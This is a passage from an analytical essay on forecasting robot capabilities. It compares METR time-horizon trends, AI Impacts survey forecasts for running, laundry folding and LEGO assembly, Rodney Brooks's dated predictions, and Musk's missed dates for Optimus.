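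METR makes a similar point about AI in general, that the date of automation will probably depend on the last skills machines acquire. In its comparison of fields, time horizons for operating websites and desktop programs were about 50 times shorter than for the other fields, but they were growing at a similar rate, so they were only about two years behind. At Tesla's pace, a 50-fold gap would take more than nine years to close. METR had data on too few lagging fields to tell whether they usually catch up or stall. Its tests also mostly leave out the skills used in management and nursing, the two most common highly paid occupations in the United States.

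METR suggested in July 2025 that even in fields where AI could replace people for only seconds or minutes, horizons might reach days or weeks within five years. Going from one minute to an eight-hour working day takes 8.9 doublings, so a field's horizon would have to double every 6.7 months to get there in five years. If it grew as slowly as that of Tesla's software, it would double only three times in that period.

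Uncertainty about each task pushes the date for the whole set later still. If robots have a 50% chance of mastering each of ten tasks by 2035, and the chances are independent, they have about a one-in-1,000 chance of mastering all ten. Real tasks share methods and hardware, so the chance would be higher, but below 50% unless success on one task guaranteed success on the others.

The human level can also change. It has barely changed in running, where the men's 5,000-metre record fell by only two seconds between 2004 and 2020. But workers get better tools, and if their productivity grew by 2% a year and the target rose with it, the 21-year wait in the example would become 22 years. The target could rise much further if workers used the robots themselves. A furniture mover who steers a lifting robot round a tight staircase may outperform both an unaided mover and an unaided robot for years.

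A gradual change in the doubling time matters more. If the first doubling takes seven months and each later one takes 10% longer than the one before, the 12.7 doublings take 13.7 years instead of 7.4. If each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, they take 4.3 years. Robot data are far too sparse to rule out either pattern.

Finally, the tasks in a benchmark may not represent other tasks. METR thinks researchers may tend to build benchmarks in fields where they expect progress soon, because a test on which every system scores zero for years is of little use. Benchmark tasks are also easy to run and score, which helps developers train models on them. A growth rate measured on such tasks may be accurate for them but too fast for tasks left out of benchmarks. Robots did ten of Holson's first 15 chores within four months, and a forecast based on that rate would have badly misjudged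 the next 15.

### Expert forecasts of running, laundry and LEGO

Past forecasts show how accurately experts have predicted these dates. AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, surveyed machine-learning researchers in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Three of the tasks it asked about require a robot body: beating the fastest human runners in a 5-kilometre race through city streets while running on two legs, folding laundry as well and as fast as the median clothing-store employee, and assembling any LEGO set from its instructions using non-specialised hardware.

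The table gives the year by which respondents thought each task had a 50% chance of being feasible. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) fitted a probability curve to each person's answers and averaged the curves. The medians come from *Through a Glass Darkly* (Alexander), which seems to have used the raw answers. For 2023, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) named six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years, and the three in the table were not among them.

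| Task | 2016, averaged curves | 2016, median | 2022, median | 2023 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 km race | 2028 | 2026 | 2032 | By 2033 | Robots have the speed |
| Laundry | 2022 | 2021.5 | 2027 | By 2033 | Robots are too slow |
| Any LEGO set | 2024 | 2026 | 2027 | By 2033 | No known demonstration |

Robots reached the running milestone about when the 2016 respondents expected and roughly six years before the 2022 median. At its half-marathon pace, Honor's D1 would cover 5 km in just under 12 minutes, faster than Joshua Cheptegei's 2020 world record of 12:35 for 5,000 metres. The robot held this pace for four times the required distance, so the 5 km task looks feasible even though the evidence comes from a different race.

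Laundry folding is already more than four years later than the 2016 respondents expected. In February 2026 robots still took at least ten times as long as people to fold jeans. A tenfold gap is 3.3 doublings, so folding speed would have to double every six or seven months to match an ordinary person's by the end of 2027. The 2022 forecast could still come true, but robots would have to get faster quickly and also fold well.

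LEGO assembly is overdue on the averaged curves and due this year on the 2016 median. Robots can put some bricks together, but "any LEGO set" includes models with thousands of small parts, and nobody appears to have shown a general-purpose robot that can build whichever set it is given. *Forecasting AI Progress* (Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues, 2022) reports similar odds from a separate 2019 survey that put each task to a small group of researchers. The median chance of success by 2029 was 58% for LEGO assembly (22 researchers) and 55% for laundry folding (16 researchers).

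### Did the experts know, or were they lucky?

The 2016 forecast for running looks less impressive beside the 2022 one. The median date for the race moved six years later in the six years between the surveys, so respondents still put it ten years away. The date for laundry moved 5.5 years later and stayed about five years away. If respondents always give the same distance, one of their forecasts will eventually be right by chance. Alexander compares these shifting dates to Platt's law, the observation that people always seem to forecast transformative AI about 30 years ahead.

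The forecast date for the LEGO task moved by only one year, as the time remaining fell from ten years to five. These round numbers may come partly from the questions. The researchers asked half the respondents how likely a task was to be feasible after set periods, such as ten years, and asked the others for the year in which the probability would reach set levels, such as 50%. For machines that outperform people at every task, the 2023 respondents gave a median of 34 years when given set periods and 17 years when given set probabilities.

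Across all the narrow tasks, *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 “Expert Survey on Progress in AI”* gives the 2016 experts a Brier score of 0.21. A Brier score is the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Perfect forecasts score 0 and always answering 50% scores 0.25, so the experts did slightly better than someone who always answered 50%. They also did slightly better than they would have if they had made every date 1.5 times nearer or further away.

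Alexander judged that the 2016 respondents were too early on six tasks and too late on six. The 2022 group was too late on all nine tasks that machines had achieved when he wrote, including some that machines had achieved before the survey. He also found almost no correlation, around 0.1 to 0.2, between the order in which the 2022 respondents expected machines to master the tasks and the order in which they did. This is a serious weakness for anyone using such surveys to decide whether running or folding will come first. (Alexander's own list slightly misstates the laundry task, as matching "the best humans" instead of the median shop employee, which would make it harder.)

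A task can also be feasible before anyone does it. AI Impacts counts a task as feasible when one of the best-resourced laboratories could achieve it in less than a year if it chose to. Few companies had a reason to build a fast-running humanoid before China started holding races, so running may have become feasible somewhat before 2026. A lack of incentive is less likely to have delayed progress on laundry, which many well-funded companies have been trying to automate because customers would pay for it.

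### How much the wording moves the date

AI Impacts also asked when machines would match people at everything, and the answers depended heavily on the wording. In 2023, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2047, but for every occupation it didn't reach 50% until 2116. The dates are 69 years apart even though the two targets are nearly identical, since an occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks.

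Grace and colleagues don't know what causes the gap. One possibility they mention is that people imagine physical work when they think of occupations but not when they think of tasks. If so, the gap may partly reflect how far respondents think robots lag behind software. Other differences between the questions could also explain it. The occupation question came after questions about particular jobs, and only the task question included the assumption that science would continue without major disruption.

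Forecasts for particular jobs also suggest that experts became more pessimistic about physical work. The journal version of *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler et al., 2025) reports that respondents in 2022 and 2023 expected surgeons, truck drivers and retail salespeople to be automated later than respondents in 2016 did. The expected date for AI researchers moved earlier. Of the physical tasks on the 2023 list, respondents expected installing the electrical wiring in a new home to be automated last, in 17 years, or about 2040.

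But when the researchers asked which occupation would be among the last to be automated, respondents mostly named intellectual ones. Computer and mathematical work received the most answers, 91, followed by science with 77. If Moravec's paradox holds, they were wrong, and manual jobs will be automated later than these. Machine-learning researchers may understand the difficulties of their own work better than those of a plumber's, so it would be useful to survey roboticists as well. An earlier survey that did so, cited in the 2017 paper by Grace and colleagues, found only a small difference in forecasts of general human-level AI. The median date was 2065 for roboticists and 2061 for AI experts.

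### Brooks's dated predictions

Brooks has a longer public record on robots than most forecasters. He built humanoids at MIT from 1992 and cofounded companies that sold cleaning robots to homes and robot arms to factories. On 1 January 2018 he published a list of dated predictions and promised to review it every year until 2050. Most take the form "no earlier than" (NET) a given year, and some also have a "by" date. The table shows his main robot predictions and their status in mid-2026, as he judged it in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*.

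| Prediction | Date | Brooks's view in mid-2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dexterous robot hands generally available | NET 2030, by 2040 ("I hope!") | Open |
| Robot that can get around almost any US home | Lab demonstration NET 2026, expensive product NET 2030, affordable product NET 2035 | No lab demonstration yet, product dates in danger |
| Robot that helps elderly people physically with several tasks | NET 2028 | Correct, called early |
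| Robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Lab demonstration NET 2025, deployment NET 2028 | Deployment date correct, called early |
| Robot that seems as intelligent, attentive and faithful as a dog | NET 2048 | Open |

Brooks judged the two 2028 predictions 18 months early because he saw no real progress towards either. He knows of no robot that can repeatedly do even one of the elder-care tasks, such as getting a person into and out of bed. He thinks demonstrations of humanoids in homes mislead people because they take place in tidy sets with wide walkways and nobody around. Figure's later trials in 30 unfamiliar homes weaken this objection, but with a 56% success rate, its robots are still far from being able to get around almost any home.

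A "no earlier than" prediction can fail only if the event happens before the stated date. Someone who had answered "no earlier than 2100" to every question would also have a perfect record so far. Brooks's correct predictions of this kind are therefore good evidence against forecasts of rapid progress but weak evidence for his own dates. His "by" predictions are more informative because they can fail if progress is slow. Brooks says he has been a little too optimistic overall.

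Brooks's scoring also depends on how he interprets his predictions. In 2018 he predicted that before 2032 no major US city would have a driverless taxi service that let riders choose their pick-up and drop-off points, even within a limited area. Waymo appears to offer this now. Brooks still lists the prediction as open, objecting that Waymo's cars need help from remote staff. But for another prediction, about taxi services in 50 cities, he agreed to count cars with remote help as driverless. By that standard, the 2032 prediction would already have failed.

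### Will dexterity stay "pathetic"?

In 2025 Brooks added a prediction that the dexterity of robots in actual use "will remain pathetic compared to human hands beyond 2036". He allows that it may improve a great deal and still be pathetic by comparison. Together with his 2018 prediction, this leaves about four years, from 2036 to 2040, for dexterous hands to become widely available.

Brooks is confident of two reasons, that companies are collecting the wrong data and that they are trying to learn the wrong thing from it. He also suspects that learning may be the wrong approach altogether. People can grasp things they can't see and handle several small objects in one hand, while most robot videos show a slow pinch between two fingers. The shortage of touch data supports his argument.

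The strongest evidence against Brooks is that robots have needed less dexterity than experts thought. In the first Humanoid Olympics, robots used cameras and simple pincers to do chores that Holson had expected to require better hands. Brooks could therefore be right about robot hands even if robots take over much of the work people do by hand. Robots would still struggle with jobs where touch matters and a camera can't see.

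He also thinks walking humanoids will stay too dangerous to work close to people unless engineers invent new mechanical systems, because the danger grows roughly with the cube of the robot's weight. By that rule, a 35 kg robot is one-eighth as dangerous as a 70 kg one. But a light robot can't support an elderly person getting out of bed, and care for the elderly is one of the main arguments for building humanoids.

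Some of his other criticisms are out of date or too broad. He wrote in January 2026 that humanoids had battery lives measured in minutes and had not demonstrated practical work. But Unitree's G1 runs for about two hours, and Figure's robot had already loaded parts at BMW. Neither fact contradicts his forecast about dexterity, since loading similar parts all day requires little of it.

### Company targets and Musk's dates for Optimus

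Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has repeatedly set dates for Optimus, the company's humanoid robot. The table lists some of the dates he gave at company events, on calls with investors and at the World Economic Forum in Davos.

| When Musk spoke | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| April 2022 | Production might start in 2023 | Missed |
| April 2024 | Useful work in Tesla's factories by the end of 2024 | Missed: in January 2026 he said Tesla was not using Optimus in its factories in a material way |
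| April 2024 | Sales outside Tesla perhaps by the end of 2025 | Missed |
| January 2026 | Sales to the public by the end of 2027 | Open |

The forecast date for sales moved two years later in 21 months, so it stayed about two years away. The two forecasts are not quite comparable, because the 2024 one covered sales to any outside customer and the 2026 one covered sales to the public. Even so, the pattern resembles the one in the survey dates for running and laundry, and is a good reason to give little weight to the exact year in the latest forecast.

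Brooks cites a more ambitious target from the head of another humanoid company, who expects the robots to be in 10% of US households by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. If production kept doubling every six months from about 16,000 in 2025, manufacturers would have made about 22 million in total by the end of 2030, and 60% of them would have to go to American homes.

Brooks considers such growth implausible for hardware. Launches of SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket grew 38% a year for eight years, a rate he describes as very high for a complex technology and admits he didn't foresee. If humanoid production grew at that rate, the world's total would not pass 13 million until about 2042. Humanoids are much cheaper and simpler to make than rockets, so their production could grow faster than 38% a year, but the shortage of gearboxes would also make it hard to quadruple production every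 year until 2030.

Other executives are more cautious. Brooks quotes a *Wall Street Journal* report from December 2025 in which several leaders of humanoid companies called the robots overhyped. Kaan Dogrusoz, who runs Weave Robotics, compared them to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s, because the idea was right but the technology wasn't ready.

### What current forecasts measure

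*The Economist*, in an article that Infobae carried in Spanish, cites experts who estimate that the first million humanoids could reach American laundry rooms and kitchens in 5 to 15 years (2031 to 2041). This is a forecast of sales, and enthusiasts might buy a million robots, enough for fewer than 1% of US households, before the robots worked well, as they did with early robot vacuum cleaners and lawn mowers. Cumulative world production would pass a million in 2028 with doublings every six months, or around the end of 2034 with growth of 38% a year. Either rate leaves time for a million to reach American homes by 2041, if enough people want them.

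In July 2026, forecasters on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, predicted that the first general AI system would arrive in October 2032. Alexander describes the requirements as answering expert-level questions on any subject, passing programming interviews, holding a convincing conversation and assembling a LEGO set. A single system has to do all of this, so the forecasters presumably expect robots to be able to assemble the LEGO set by then. The forecasters have a decent record on AI, though Alexander reports that they beat a simple statistical rule by a smaller margin on AI questions than on questions in general.

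The table puts these forecasts beside some from earlier sections. Holson's and Playter's dates count from 2026.

| Forecaster | What would have to happen | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Gajewski, Pantograph | A robot assembles robots like itself | Within two years |
| Humanoid company head, quoted by Brooks | Humanoids in 10% of US households | 2030 |
| Playter, formerly Boston Dynamics | Robots start to enter homes | 2031–2036 |
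| Experts cited by *The Economist* | A million humanoids in US homes | 2031–2041 |
| Metaculus | One AI system passes a set of tests, including LEGO | 2032 |
| Holson | Home robots in general | 2032 or later |
| Brooks | Dexterous hands generally available | 2030–2040 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 |
| AI Impacts survey, 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 |

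Moravec's dates for human-level robots, 2040 to 2050, fall near the survey's date for every task.

Many of these forecasts are compatible. A million American households could own robots by 2035 while the robots' hands remained far worse than human ones, which would be consistent with the forecasts of both Brooks and *The Economist*. Forecasts can also differ by years because they refer to different stages of development. Brooks's schedule for a robot that gets around almost any home puts the earliest affordable product at least nine years after the earliest laboratory demonstration. The AI Impacts surveys concern feasibility in a well-funded laboratory, while *The Economist* counts robots that people have bought.

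Brooks and the head of the humanoid company really disagree about how fast robots will improve, because they have in mind the same robots in the same homes. Gajewski and Brooks probably disagree about this too, since assembling a robot involves cables, connectors and small screws, and a machine that could do all of it within two years would have improved much faster than Brooks thinks possible.

Testers should be able to settle disagreements about the rate of improvement fairly quickly if they keep the tasks and the harness fixed. Over the next two years, ability would grow about twofold at Tesla's rate, 11-fold at the seven-month doubling rate and nearly 12,000-fold at Robocurve's, so even small trials could be enough to distinguish between them.
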